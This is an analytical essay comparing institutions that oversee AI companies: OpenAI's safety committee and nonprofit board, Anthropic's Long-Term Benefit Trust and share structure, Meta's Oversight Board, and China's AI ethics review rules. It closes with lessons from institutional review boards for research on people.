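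A lack of staff would be particularly hard to excuse because the nonprofit already has the right to demand staff. If the nonprofit and the company disagree about what the nonprofit reasonably needs, California's memorandum lets the nonprofit's board decide. The committee's supporters on that board could therefore get it a team of engineers without a new law, but they would first have to persuade their colleagues, most of whom are also responsible for the company that would pay.

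In September 2026 the nonprofit had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on charity law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many people on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". By the campaign's count, six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run companies that are OpenAI customers. A customer can still be a strict director, and might even want safer products.

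OpenAI has since dealt with part of this complaint. Later in September it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, to the nonprofit's board. He attends meetings of the company's board as a non-voting observer. His appointment meets Delaware's requirement that OpenAI have, within a year of the restructuring, a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. California's version refers to a "current" director, which read strictly means someone already on the board in October 2025, though it would be odd for the state to object to a safety expert on that ground.

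Christiano can question technical claims that most directors would have to take on trust. But if nobody else has joined or left, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still serve on both boards. One more expert also can't replace staff who read test results every day.

In October 2025 OpenAI set up another source of outside advice, an advisory board called the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. Kolter told O'Brien that his committee's concerns include the effects of chatbots on people's mental health. So the committee could make the council's advice a condition of release, if council members had a way to bring the committee a warning that management had rejected.

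OpenAI also promised the two states that it would report publicly on progress towards its mission at least once a year. It had published no such report when the campaign Not For Private Gain wrote in September 2026, the month before the restructuring's first anniversary. The campaign wants OpenAI to disclose when and why the committee delayed models, what staff it has, and what it knew before the Hugging Face attack. It also asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which would help show how far "safety and security" extends. The agreements don't require any of this detail, so OpenAI could meet its obligation without mentioning the committee.

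## Do bodies chosen or funded at arm's length hold more power? Anthropic's trust and Meta's Oversight Board

Most of the directors who oversee OpenAI's safety committee also serve on the company's board. Anthropic and Meta have tried to put more distance between executives and their overseers. At Anthropic, trustees who own none of its shares elect most of the directors. At Meta, a trust pays outsiders to rule on what people may post on its platforms. No executive could end either body as easily as Google ended its advisory council, which it closed with an editor's note. But neither body routinely decides whether a new AI model goes on sale.

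### Anthropic's trustees

Four of the Long-Term Benefit Trust's five seats were filled in October 2026, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The other members are Richard Fontaine, who heads the think tank Center for a New American Security; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, the astrophysicist.

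None of the four trustees made a career in AI safety. The trust once had a specialist, Paul Christiano. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* records that he stepped down in April 2024 for a government job. He now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

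Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Anthropic says they consult the company when electing successors.

The founders also helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve Anthropic's mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. He called choosing five people for such a job "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

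Trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, but one who hopes for an executive job there has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives, which could compromise the trust's independence. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing public suggests that the prospect of a job influenced him as a trustee. A rule barring the company from hiring trustees for a few years after they leave would remove the doubt.

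### Four seats out of seven

Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November 2026. It has five classes of common stock and sells only one to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The table is based on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October.

| Class | Who holds it | What the holders vote on |
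|---|---|---|
| A | Investors, including the public | General matters, with one vote per share |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | General matters, with 50.1 percent of all votes |
| T | The trust | The election and removal of most of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

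The founders' 50.1 percent of the vote lets them decide shareholder proposals and choose three of the seven directors even if every other shareholder disagrees, but they have no vote on the four directors the trust chooses. If the founders can't reach a majority among themselves, their votes are split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary shares.

The trust's majority is less secure than four seats out of seven suggests. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, when the trust fills one particular seat of the four, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to a vote of employees. So the trust can fill only three seats entirely on its own, one short of a majority.

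Employees might well side with the trust, though OpenAI's staff sided with the chief executive in 2023. Anthropic's nominating committee isn't independent of management either. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from needing an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to give its president, Daniela Amodei, a seat on the committee, which lets an executive help check the trust.

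As far as is known, the trust has used its power only to appoint directors. Its appointees include Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors made up a majority of the board.

The trust lost its majority when Jay Kreps resigned as a director in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in late October. That left three directors the trust had chosen and three it hadn't, and loops notes that the charter in force before the listing let the chief executive break a tie. The trust was responsible for filling the seat, but it went about five months without the majority that is its main source of power. Perhaps good candidates without conflicts of interest were hard to find.

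### Changing the trust and enforcing it

For three years outsiders knew the trust's general design but couldn't read its terms. Four days before the filing, Theo Francis of the Wall Street Journal still called the trust opaque, in an article that Bilanz published in translation as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).

The original design, which Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes, allowed three ways to amend the arrangement:

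- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders could act without the trustees. The size of the supermajority would grow over time, as the technology became more powerful.

Anthropic described the last of these as a failsafe for stockholders. It also made early critics doubt whether the trust could ever defy the stockholders.

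The listing has made the founders more important here. Stokel-Walker reports that changes to the structure now need substantial agreement from several parties. If a stockholder supermajority can still change the structure, and the founders' 50.1 percent counts towards it, outside investors can't reach that supermajority without the founders. That would protect the trust from shareholders who want faster profits, but not from the founders. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

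Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so ordinary shareholders will take longer to replace the directors.

Few outsiders can go to court if the company ignores the trust. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that outside shareholders can enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10 percent of the relevant votes for a year and keep that stake until the case ends. Reuters expected the listing to value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, so such a stake could cost more than $100 billion. By contrast, shareholders in a listed company need only $2 million of shares to sue over its public benefit duty in Delaware. The trustees, the company and the founders' entity can also enforce the trust agreement, so in practice enforcement depends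 on a dispute among these insiders.

Others worry more about overseers whom the owners can't remove. Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, had an independent board that its parent company, Unilever, could not easily dismiss. The law professor Jesse Fried called this "an ill-considered arrangement" in an interview with Fortune (2026), which compares it to OpenAI's nonprofit control before 2025. The objection is strong for an ice cream company but weaker for one whose product could hurt millions of people who own no shares, because the trust exists to protect their interests. But trustees can also be wrong or inattentive, and they currently answer mostly to one another.

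### Who decides on a release at Anthropic

Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studies whether the model could help cyberattackers. Anthropic may then delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. Under the company's own safety rules, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether the plan to develop or deploy the model can go ahead. A board committee on safety and risk, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, helps oversee this work.

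The trust is normally outside that chain of decision, but Sharma describes one exception. The board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, which sets out the assessment, if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds relatively little to the risks other developers' systems already pose. This increases the trust's formal power, because in 2025 the policy gave it only notice of a deployment.

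It is also a sensible place for a veto, because every company in a race can argue that its rivals will release something just as dangerous, and the argument is most tempting when a delay would be most expensive. However, executives are the first to judge how heavily their case relies on that argument. If they conclude instead that the safeguards are good enough, they don't need the trust's approval. Sharma asks who makes sure that the company gets the approvals it needs, and how management, the board and the trust would resolve a disagreement.

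The trust must also get advance notice of certain other actions. As examples, loops gives transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. The notice presumably gives the trust time to act through its directors.

Suppose the trustees object to an ordinary release that is ten days away. They can advise against it or ask the directors they appointed to overrule Amodei. If those directors disagree, the trustees would have to replace them, probably after the release. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit mandate for management to defer to the board on such decisions. The trust may still have some informal influence, since a chief executive has good reason to listen to the people who choose most of the board. Outsiders can't tell how much, because the trust's advice is private.

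Sharma adds that a company has to be able to afford a pause, and suggests that directors ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch, including the computing bills and the promises to customers. A committee will find it much harder to insist on a delay if it learns during the dispute that one would cause a financial crisis.

### How Meta's Oversight Board works

Meta's Oversight Board does decide individual cases, but they are about posts and accounts. Meta created it after admitting that people had used its platforms to incite violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar and to try to sway elections. The company "wanted out of the hotseat", Board members wrote in Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn from Social Media's Tribulations*.

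Meta funds the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, to which it committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the Board's code of conduct, but not for how they decided a case. Meta therefore can't punish an unwelcome ruling by taking the money back or dismissing whoever wrote it. But it can refuse to add money when the trust runs low, so members who want the Board to survive have some reason to avoid a complete break with the company.

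The Board's two main powers are ruling on particular posts and making policy recommendations. Its rulings bind Meta unless carrying them out would break the law. Meta doesn't have to follow the recommendations, but it must respond to them publicly. The Board publishes its reasons and keeps a public tracker of its recommendations.

In a September 2026 case, the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a Facebook deepfake that faked a British local politician's views on immigration. The Board found that the video contained hate speech against refugees (Oversight Board, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*). It also ordered the removal of a deepfake of a Muslim campaigner and made nine recommendations, according to Constantin (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*. Meta had to take down the two videos but was free to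 reject all nine recommendations, which could have affected far more people.

The Board's recommendations matter because it can hear so few cases. In 2021, its first full year, it received more than a million appeals and decided 20 of them. But a high acceptance rate for recommendations could overstate the Board's influence, since translating a rule into another language is much easier for Meta than changing the rule.

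### Disputes with Meta since January 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, and it loosened its rules on hateful speech. That April, the Board criticised the company for acting hastily and for not disclosing what it had done to check the effects on human rights. But the Board can overturn only decisions about posts, so it could not reverse these changes. Google's managers were similarly free when they rewrote the principles that its internal reviewers applied.

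More recent disputes have been about how Meta enforces its rules. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Board said a ban raised "serious questions" about due process in how Meta deactivates accounts. On 20 October the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) issued a statement about Meta's handling of the elections in Brazil and of the Instagram account of "No Kings", a protest movement against Trump. Combs's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026) reports that Meta blamed technical glitches for removing the content, while critics complained of suppression.

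Outsiders would need Meta's internal records to find out which explanation is right. A body that mostly rules on single posts would struggle to trace a fault in an automated system. Speed also matters, because removing political content just before an election can do most of its harm within days. A public statement may get the content restored faster than a formal ruling would, but it relies on embarrassing the company.

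### Lessons for AI companies

Several members of Meta's Oversight Board think AI companies should learn from it. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) ask whether frontier developers will learn the lessons of social media before or after a disaster.

Suzanne Nossel, another member, has written about the 80-page "constitution" in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, she calls it "simultaneously heartening, earnest and deeply alarming". Anthropic hopes, among other things, that Claude will be caring, compassionate and wise, but Nossel objects that this is about "vibes, not rights".

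The objection is also practical, because an outsider who had to judge whether a chatbot was wise enough would have much less to judge by than the Oversight Board does. The Board can tell Meta that it misapplied a rule because Meta has published rules on subjects such as nudity, bullying and fraud. A short list of what users are entitled to would give an appeals body something to enforce. But a model that follows only a list may do badly in situations nobody foresaw, so the list would have to supplement the broader document.

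Nossel, Yoshino and Lemos all recommend something like the institution they belong to. They also know better than most people how such a body works, and their argument that companies should not be the only judges of their own rules doesn't depend on their roles there.

I would be more cautious about how far the model transfers.

A company can take down a post after a ruling, but it can't fully reverse the release of a model, especially one that anyone can download. Appeals would also miss some of the worst dangers, because a person who gets a chatbot's help with a weapon has no reason to complain. In March 2026 Just Security published a call for several kinds of independent overseer at once, including oversight boards, watchdog groups, academic laboratories and councils of users. This mix would suit AI better than an appeals body alone, since a laboratory can test for problems that users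 never report.

### What distance from management adds

Security of tenure is the clearest gain from both designs. Meta's executives can't dismiss a Board member over a ruling, and Anthropic's trustees own no shares that would fall in value if a launch were delayed. Another gain is that the Oversight Board publishes its reasons, which lets anyone compare a ruling with what Meta then did. Anthropic's trust announces its appointments but not its advice, so outsiders can't make the same comparison.

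Choosing or funding overseers at arm's length does little to help them learn of decisions in time, and may make it harder. The trustees Shah and Fontaine each run another organisation, and the trust relies largely on Anthropic's staff for what it knows about a new model. The Oversight Board usually considers a problem after a post has gone up or come down. It also had no part in approving Meta's chatbot rules, which the company reviewed internally.

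Anthropic could close much of this gap without changing its ownership by giving the trust its own technical staff, early notice of every major release and the right to delay one.

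## China's rule requiring AI ethics committees

Chinese companies have less freedom than Anthropic and Meta, which chose to set up their overseers and decided what those overseers could do. Since December 2023 a national rule has required some organisations that do AI research to have an ethics committee, and since March 2026 a second rule has set out how these committees must review AI projects. Together the rules come close to what supporters of an internal mandate want, because they require a committee inside the company to approve certain projects and a panel of outside experts to check the committee's judgement on the riskiest ones.

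Both rules are "trial" measures that government departments issued, not statutes that the legislature passed.

### Who must have a committee

The 2023 measures cover science in general, from animal experiments to brain implants. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated them as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). An organisation must have a committee if it works in a field such as medicine or AI and its research involves "sensitive" areas of ethics. The measures don't define "sensitive". Other organisations may set up a committee if they need one.

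The second rule, the Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services, applies this system to AI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *China*, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and nine other departments adopted it on 20 March 2026. It covers AI research and development in mainland China that could raise ethical problems for people's dignity, lives or health, public order, or the environment and sustainable development.

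The Chinese text, reprinted by the Institute of Physics, Chinese Academy of Sciences, requires committees only in line with the 2023 article, so the duty still depends on whether the research is sensitive. A ten-person firm that sells scheduling software could probably do without one. Some commentary overstates the duty. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, for example, says that every university, research institution and company developing AI must have a committee.

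The duty to get a review is separate from the duty to have a committee. A company that has no committee, or whose committee isn't able to review a project, must still send projects that pose ethical risks to an outside service centre. Unlike the American FRONTIER Act, the Chinese measures have no threshold for computing power or revenue.

Provincial authorities and national ministries may set up these service centres. The centres partly address the complaint that a mandate favours large companies, because each centre can spread its staff costs over many clients. But companies choose which centre to commission, so a centre that wants repeat business has some reason to be lenient. Government supervision should help limit this.

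### Members and votes

A committee needs at least seven members, including experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. Some must come from other organisations, though the measures don't specify how many. Members serve terms of up to five years and can serve again.

At least five members must attend a meeting, and any decision needs the support of two-thirds of those present. If five attend, approval takes four votes, so four employees could approve a project over the objection of the only outsider, but any two members could block it. An organisation that goes ahead without a required approval breaks the rules, so a deadlock holds up the project.

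The committee has 30 days, or longer for complicated cases, to approve a project, send it back for revision and another review, or refuse it. An official explanation, MIIT's *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), confirms that a revised project must come back for review, although Geopolitechs translates this option as "approval after modification", which would be weaker. Applicants have three working days to appeal a decision, and can appeal only to the same committee. If it finds their reasons good enough, it must decide again within seven working days.

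Two committee members can review and approve a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life, but if either has doubts, the full procedure applies. In a public emergency, the committee should normally finish its review within 72 hours.

### The second review

Three kinds of AI development need a second review by outside experts:

- systems that closely combine people and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
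- models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide "social consciousness";
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

A list attached to the 2023 measures already included nearly the same three entries, alongside items such as research that alters the genes of human embryos. The 2026 measures have a separate list for AI, which the ministries can change as they see fit.

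Suppose a private company in Shanghai wants to develop a robot that keeps elderly people company. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, suggest that companion robots may belong in the first category because they affect users' emotions. If so, the project would go through six steps:

1. Application. The project leader gives the committee a plan that covers the algorithms, data, tests and intended users. The leader also supplies a risk assessment, plans for monitoring and emergencies, and a written promise to follow the ethics rules.
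2. First review. The committee meets and considers human well-being, fairness, control, transparency, traceable responsibility and privacy. For this robot, members might ask whether lonely users will become dependent on it and whether its cameras will record visitors.
3. Second review. If the committee is in favour, the company applies to the responsible department of Shanghai's government. (A state-owned company under the central government would apply to a national ministry.) The department appoints a panel of at least five leading experts in the field, plus experts in areas such as ethics and law. Nobody from the company's committee may take part. The panel judges whether the committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable, and approval needs two-thirds of the whole panel. The department should reply within 30 days.
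4. Decision. The committee makes the final decision on the basis of the panel's opinion.
5. Registration. Within 30 days of approval, the company enters its plan and the results of both reviews on a national platform.
6. Follow-up. The committee normally looks at the project again at least every six months, instead of the usual 12, and can suspend or end it. If the risks change greatly, the company has to go through both reviews again.

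The two reviews could take 60 days, plus time to prepare the paperwork. That is a serious delay for a company racing its competitors, although later changes that don't add to the risk can use the quicker procedure.

The panel sees only projects that the committee has passed, so it can correct a committee that is too lenient but can't reverse a wrongful refusal. It might also miss some of a lenient committee's worst mistakes, because under the 2023 measures the committee itself decides whether a project is on the list. Whether a robot has a "strong" effect on emotions is a matter of judgement, and a committee that wanted to help its colleagues could judge the effect mild.

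A project is also exempt from the second review if it already needs registration, filing or official approval under other rules, such as those on recommendation algorithms or generative AI, and those procedures also check ethics. MIIT says the exemption is meant to spare companies duplicate work. 段 and colleagues cite a companion product that has completed the safety assessment and algorithm filing for humanlike AI services, which have had their own rules since July 2026. If the filing covers ethics, the company needn't apply to the expert panel. The exemption could cover many consumer products, and how much scrutiny they lose will depend on how seriously the other regulators treat ethics.

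A bigger gap is that neither set of measures requires a separate approval just before release. The measures regulate research and development, and 段 and colleagues advise companies to deal with ethics during product design. The gap matters most for general-purpose models, because reviewers can't fully predict their abilities early on. Project leaders must report changes in risk, and a committee could schedule a follow-up review before a launch, but it could also wait until months afterwards.

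### What changed from the draft

MIIT had published a draft in August 2025, which is available in English as CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). The final text differs from the draft in several ways.

| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a committee | Organisations "with the necessary prerequisites" | Organisations that the 2023 measures require to have one |
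| Risks the applicant must assess | Those from intended use, misuse and abuse | Those from expected applications, with measures for monitoring and early warning |
| Privacy | Not a separate subject of review | One of the six subjects |
| Service centres | No bar on one centre doing both reviews of a project | One centre may not do both |
| Laws named for penalties | The law on scientific and technological progress | That law and the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information |

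Most of these changes make the rule stricter. Under the draft, a company could perhaps have avoided setting up a committee by arguing that it lacked the means.

By contrast, the change on misuse weakens the rule. Under the draft, a company developing a model to find new medicines would have had to consider in its application whether somebody could use the model to design poisons, the danger that Stanford's reviewers pressed one team to address. The final text mentions only the risks of expected uses. A good committee would still ask about poisons, but it could no longer reject an application as incomplete because the applicant hadn't considered them.

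### How far a committee can defy its company

The Chinese measures provide some of the six powers that a statute would need to give a review body, which are listed in the earlier discussion of an internal mandate.

| Power | What the measures provide | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Project leaders must apply for review, report changes in risk and supply papers for follow-up reviews; the rules forbid falsifying documents | An express right to inspect systems and records |
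| Protected tenure | Terms of up to five years | A minimum term, and protection from removal |
| Own staff | The company must supply necessary staff, offices and money | A say for the committee in what is necessary |
| Stop power | The committee can refuse a project, or suspend or end one already under way | A separate approval before release |
| Published overrides | Management may not override a refusal | Publication of the committee's decisions |
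| A direct line to a regulator | The organisation reports on the committee's work every year, and anyone may report violations to the authorities | A ban on punishing people who do |

On paper, this gives a committee more authority than the committees at Microsoft or Google have, because the law bars management from proceeding without a required approval. OpenAI's safety committee can also halt a release, but that power comes from the company's agreements with two American states.

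Appointments are the rule's weak point. The company must take "effective measures" to keep the committee independent, but the rule doesn't specify who chooses its members or who can remove them. Presumably management does both. A chief executive can't lawfully overrule a refusal, but could replace the members who voted to refuse, change the project slightly and have the project leader apply again. The 2023 measures forbid interfering with or obstructing an ethics review, and an official who learned of the dismissals might treat them as obstruction.

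Members can also face penalties for neglecting their duties, abusing their position or helping to falsify an application, which gives them a personal reason to resist pressure from managers. They can reply that approving a project might be illegal, a stronger argument than most of the Western reviewers in earlier sections had. But these penalties could also make members too cautious, or more concerned with complete paperwork than with the project itself.

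The penalty a company would face for a violation is hard to predict. The 2026 measures have no separate system of penalties, according to *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* from SESEC, a European standards office in China. Officials have to use existing laws, so the punishment for skipping a review depends on which law they apply. Under the 2023 measures, companies are mainly responsible for investigating violations by their own staff. A higher authority investigates when the suspect is the company or one of the people in charge of it.

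### Safety and political control

The government can also use this system for political control. In a preface to its translation of the draft, CSET says the committees' job is to make sure that technology doesn't endanger lives "or undermine the Communist Party-led social order". That phrase is CSET's interpretation, not the draft's wording, but there are good reasons for it. Both the draft and the final measures count threats to public order as ethical risks and single out systems that can mobilise public opinion. MIIT traces the policy to a 2022 document from the central offices of the Party and the government. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates what people may publish online, is one of the ten departments behind the final measures.

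Most of the review questions are less political. A committee must consider whether training data are fair, whether users can control a system, whether logs make it possible to trace responsibility, and whether developers have taken steps against "algorithmic exploitation", a term Geopolitechs connects with how ride-hailing and food delivery platforms treat workers. An American or European ethics committee could use most of the same questions.

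The category on public opinion can serve both purposes. A system that floods social media with persuasive lies would be dangerous in any country, so it makes sense to review it before anyone builds it. But a committee could use the same category to refuse an app that helps people organise complaints against local officials. Because the authorities decide what counts as a threat to public order, it would be risky for a company's committee to be more permissive than they are.

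The measures therefore do more to make committees independent of the company than of the state. Officials choose the expert panels and supervise the service centres. A committee could in principle refuse a surveillance project that the police wanted, but its members would then depend on the same government to protect them from their employer. This is a more serious version of Londono's worry that American regulators might use their power over companies to influence speech.

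The procedure could still be useful elsewhere. Another country could copy the combination of a company committee and an outside panel, leave out the category on public opinion, and let an independent body or a court choose the experts. That country could learn something from China's experience about whether the procedure works, but less about how its own companies would respond to it.

### What is known about practice

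By December 2026 there was very little evidence of what the committees had done. Organisations have to register a committee on the national platform within 30 days of setting it up, so the government should know how many have registered one, but no total for companies appears to be public. There is also no publicly known case of a committee refusing an AI project under either set of measures, or of officials punishing a company for avoiding review.

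The 2026 measures are still new. In May, MIIT launched a pilot programme in provincial-level regions that already have national AI pilot zones. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that its tasks include helping organisations set up committees, exploring how to build service centres and trying out reviews. Parts of the system were therefore still being built after the measures took effect. The lack of information about the 2023 measures is harder to excuse, because they have been in force for three years and already required committees for sensitive AI research.

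SenseTime, an AI company listed in Hong Kong, has published a fairly detailed account of its own committee. SenseTime's *Sustainability Report 2024* dates the committee to 2020, so the company didn't need either rule to create it. In its report for 2025, SenseTime describes a committee of executives and outside experts, with an ethics team that reviews products at three stages:

- When a project starts, the business team fills in a self-assessment and the ethics team grades the risk from E0 (no AI) to E4 (prohibited). The business team must redesign or abandon an E4 product.
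- Before release, the ethics team reviews the product again. A product that fails can't go on sale until the team has fixed the problems and it has passed another review.
- After release, the ethics team monitors medium- and high-risk products or checks them at random.

This process covers the moment before release, which the national measures don't address. Like Microsoft's, it starts from what the product team tells reviewers. The report doesn't explain how the ethics team's decisions relate to the committee vote that the national measures require.

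SenseTime had helped write 34 AI ethics standards by the end of 2024, 13 of them international. But the ethics sections of its two reports don't include the number of products it reviewed, sent back or abandoned. Microsoft at least publishes the number of sensitive cases its staff submit. An outside firm audited SenseTime's ethics process, including its review projects, in 2024. The company promised improvements based on the results but didn't describe the findings.

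SenseTime has also taken part in a government pilot to certify ethics committees. Certification could help expose committees that exist only on paper. It would show less about whether a committee with good procedures would refuse a product its company badly wanted to sell.

Chinese experts emphasize different next steps. Zhu (2026), in *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*, quotes Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University, who wants oversight that leaves room for experiments and failure. Wei Yiming, who chairs an expert committee on ethics in industry and information technology, wants researchers to turn abstract principles into technical indicators that reviewers can measure. Indicators would make it harder for a committee sympathetic to the company to approve a project without proper scrutiny, but they could also encourage companies to aim for the score. Some subjects on the list, such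 as human well-being, are also hard to measure.

The government will soon have better information than outsiders do. By 31 March 2027, each organisation with a committee must report on the committee's work in 2026 and on any projects from the list. The most useful figure would be how often the expert panels disagreed with company committees. If panels rejected many projects that committees had passed, that would be good evidence that the committees were too lenient, but a low number might mean either that the committees were strict or that the panels were equally lenient. The measures don't require the ministries to publish any of these figures.

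## What required review has achieved in research, finance, privacy and aviation

China's measures are too recent to show whether a legal duty gives a review body real power. Four other systems have longer records: the boards that review research on people, the audit committees of listed companies, the data protection officers of European organisations, and the Boeing employees who certify aircraft for the US government. Proposals for AI have borrowed from most of them. The effects of each system are hard to isolate because its rules began to apply to most of its field at about the same time, leaving few similar organisations for comparison.

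### Institutional review boards

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began recording the course of syphilis in African American men at Tuskegee, Alabama. Penicillin had become the standard treatment by 1943, but nobody offered it to the infected men until the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972. Two years later Congress passed the National Research Act. The Act required organisations that asked the federal health department to fund research on people to set up an institutional review board (IRB), according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress.

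Institutional review boards (IRBs) can refuse or suspend a study without the institution's consent, a power many people want AI review bodies to have. How well IRBs use that power is harder to judge.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested commercial review boards with a fictitious study. In *Human Subjects Research*, Kutz (2009) told Congress that investigators invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a product to help women heal after surgery. According to The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*, they based the product on a real one that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had withdrawn from the market. The investigators sent the plan to three boards that seemed to require little initial paperwork, which was why they chose them.

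One board thought the device was "probably very safe" and approved the study unanimously after asking for a simpler consent form. It never checked the company's false claim that the FDA had already cleared the device, although a search of the FDA's online database would have shown that it had not. A member of another board called the same plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board", and an employee of the third called it "junk".

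Three boards chosen this way can't show how common careless reviews are. But all three had the same legal powers, and only two used them well.

The investigators also invented a fictitious review board, used a mailbox as its office, and advertised "Fast Approval!" The health department registered the board, and a real company sent it plans for a trial involving invasive surgery. The office responsible for registrations didn't check whether the information was true. It had three employees to handle about 300 board registrations and 300 related applications a month.

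The FDA sent Coast IRB, the board that approved the fake device, a warning letter listing five "serious violations". CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation* reports that the board soon announced it was closing. The law had penalties for bad boards, but the FDA acted against this one only after an undercover operation.

### Commercial boards and rare inspections

The system had become much more commercial by the time of GAO's 2023 report. Independent boards, which don't belong to an organisation that conducts or sponsors research, reviewed 25 percent of research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48 percent in 2021. The pandemic probably inflated the 2021 figure by closing research at hospitals and universities. Two firms backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, did about 92 percent of the independent boards' reviews, or roughly 44 percent of the total.

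Some experts told GAO that a board with investors to satisfy may be too eager to approve a client's study quickly. In GAO's small sample, two independent boards took about three weeks to reach final approval, while two boards attached to institutions took about 18 weeks. The faster approvals don't necessarily reflect carelessness, since independent boards often meet several times a week and can pay their members, while university boards rely mostly on volunteers with other jobs.

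University boards have conflicts of interest too. GAO cites a 2015 survey of board members at academic institutions in which a quarter of those with a conflict had voted on a study it affected, which the federal rule forbids. Disclosure had improved, with 20 percent saying they didn't always reveal a conflict to the board, down from 45 percent in a 2005 survey.

Regulators rarely find out about such breaches. From 2010 to 2021, the health department's Office for Human Research Protections completed an average of seven inspections a year, although more than 1,600 organisations ran boards under its supervision. At that rate, inspecting them all would take over two centuries. About half of its routine inspections found a board breaking the rules, but the office imposed no restrictions as a result. The FDA carried out about 133 inspections a year and restricted the work of eight boards in 12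 years. In its letters, the FDA most often cited inadequate minutes and missing written procedures.

Neither the Office for Human Research Protections nor the FDA had assessed how well review boards protect the people in studies, partly because a board is only one of several safeguards and nobody has a validated measure of its contribution. GAO recommended that the agencies look for one. By December 2025, GAO had closed that recommendation because they had consulted experts, though they had adopted no new measure. The Office for Human Research Protections blamed staff cuts for slow progress on other recommendations. The FDA had found that independent boards did about half of the reviews it regulates but made up less than 5 percent of the boards it selected for inspection. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years.

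### Delay and inconsistency

The burden of IRB review is easier to measure than its benefits. *The Cost of Institutional Review Boards in Academic Medical Centers* (Sugarman and colleagues, 2005) put the median cost of running the boards at about $740,000 a year per centre. Review also takes researchers' time. *Impact of IRB Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) reported on seeking approval for one observational study at 43 sites run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One site exempted the study from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full one, and one rejected it as too risky. The median wait for approval was 286 days, and the process took about 4,680 hours of staff time.

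These boards applied the same federal criteria. A board must decide, for instance, whether the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits, and sensible people can disagree about that. An AI review body would find this judgment even harder, because most of the people at risk from a model are not its research subjects and nobody can list them in advance.

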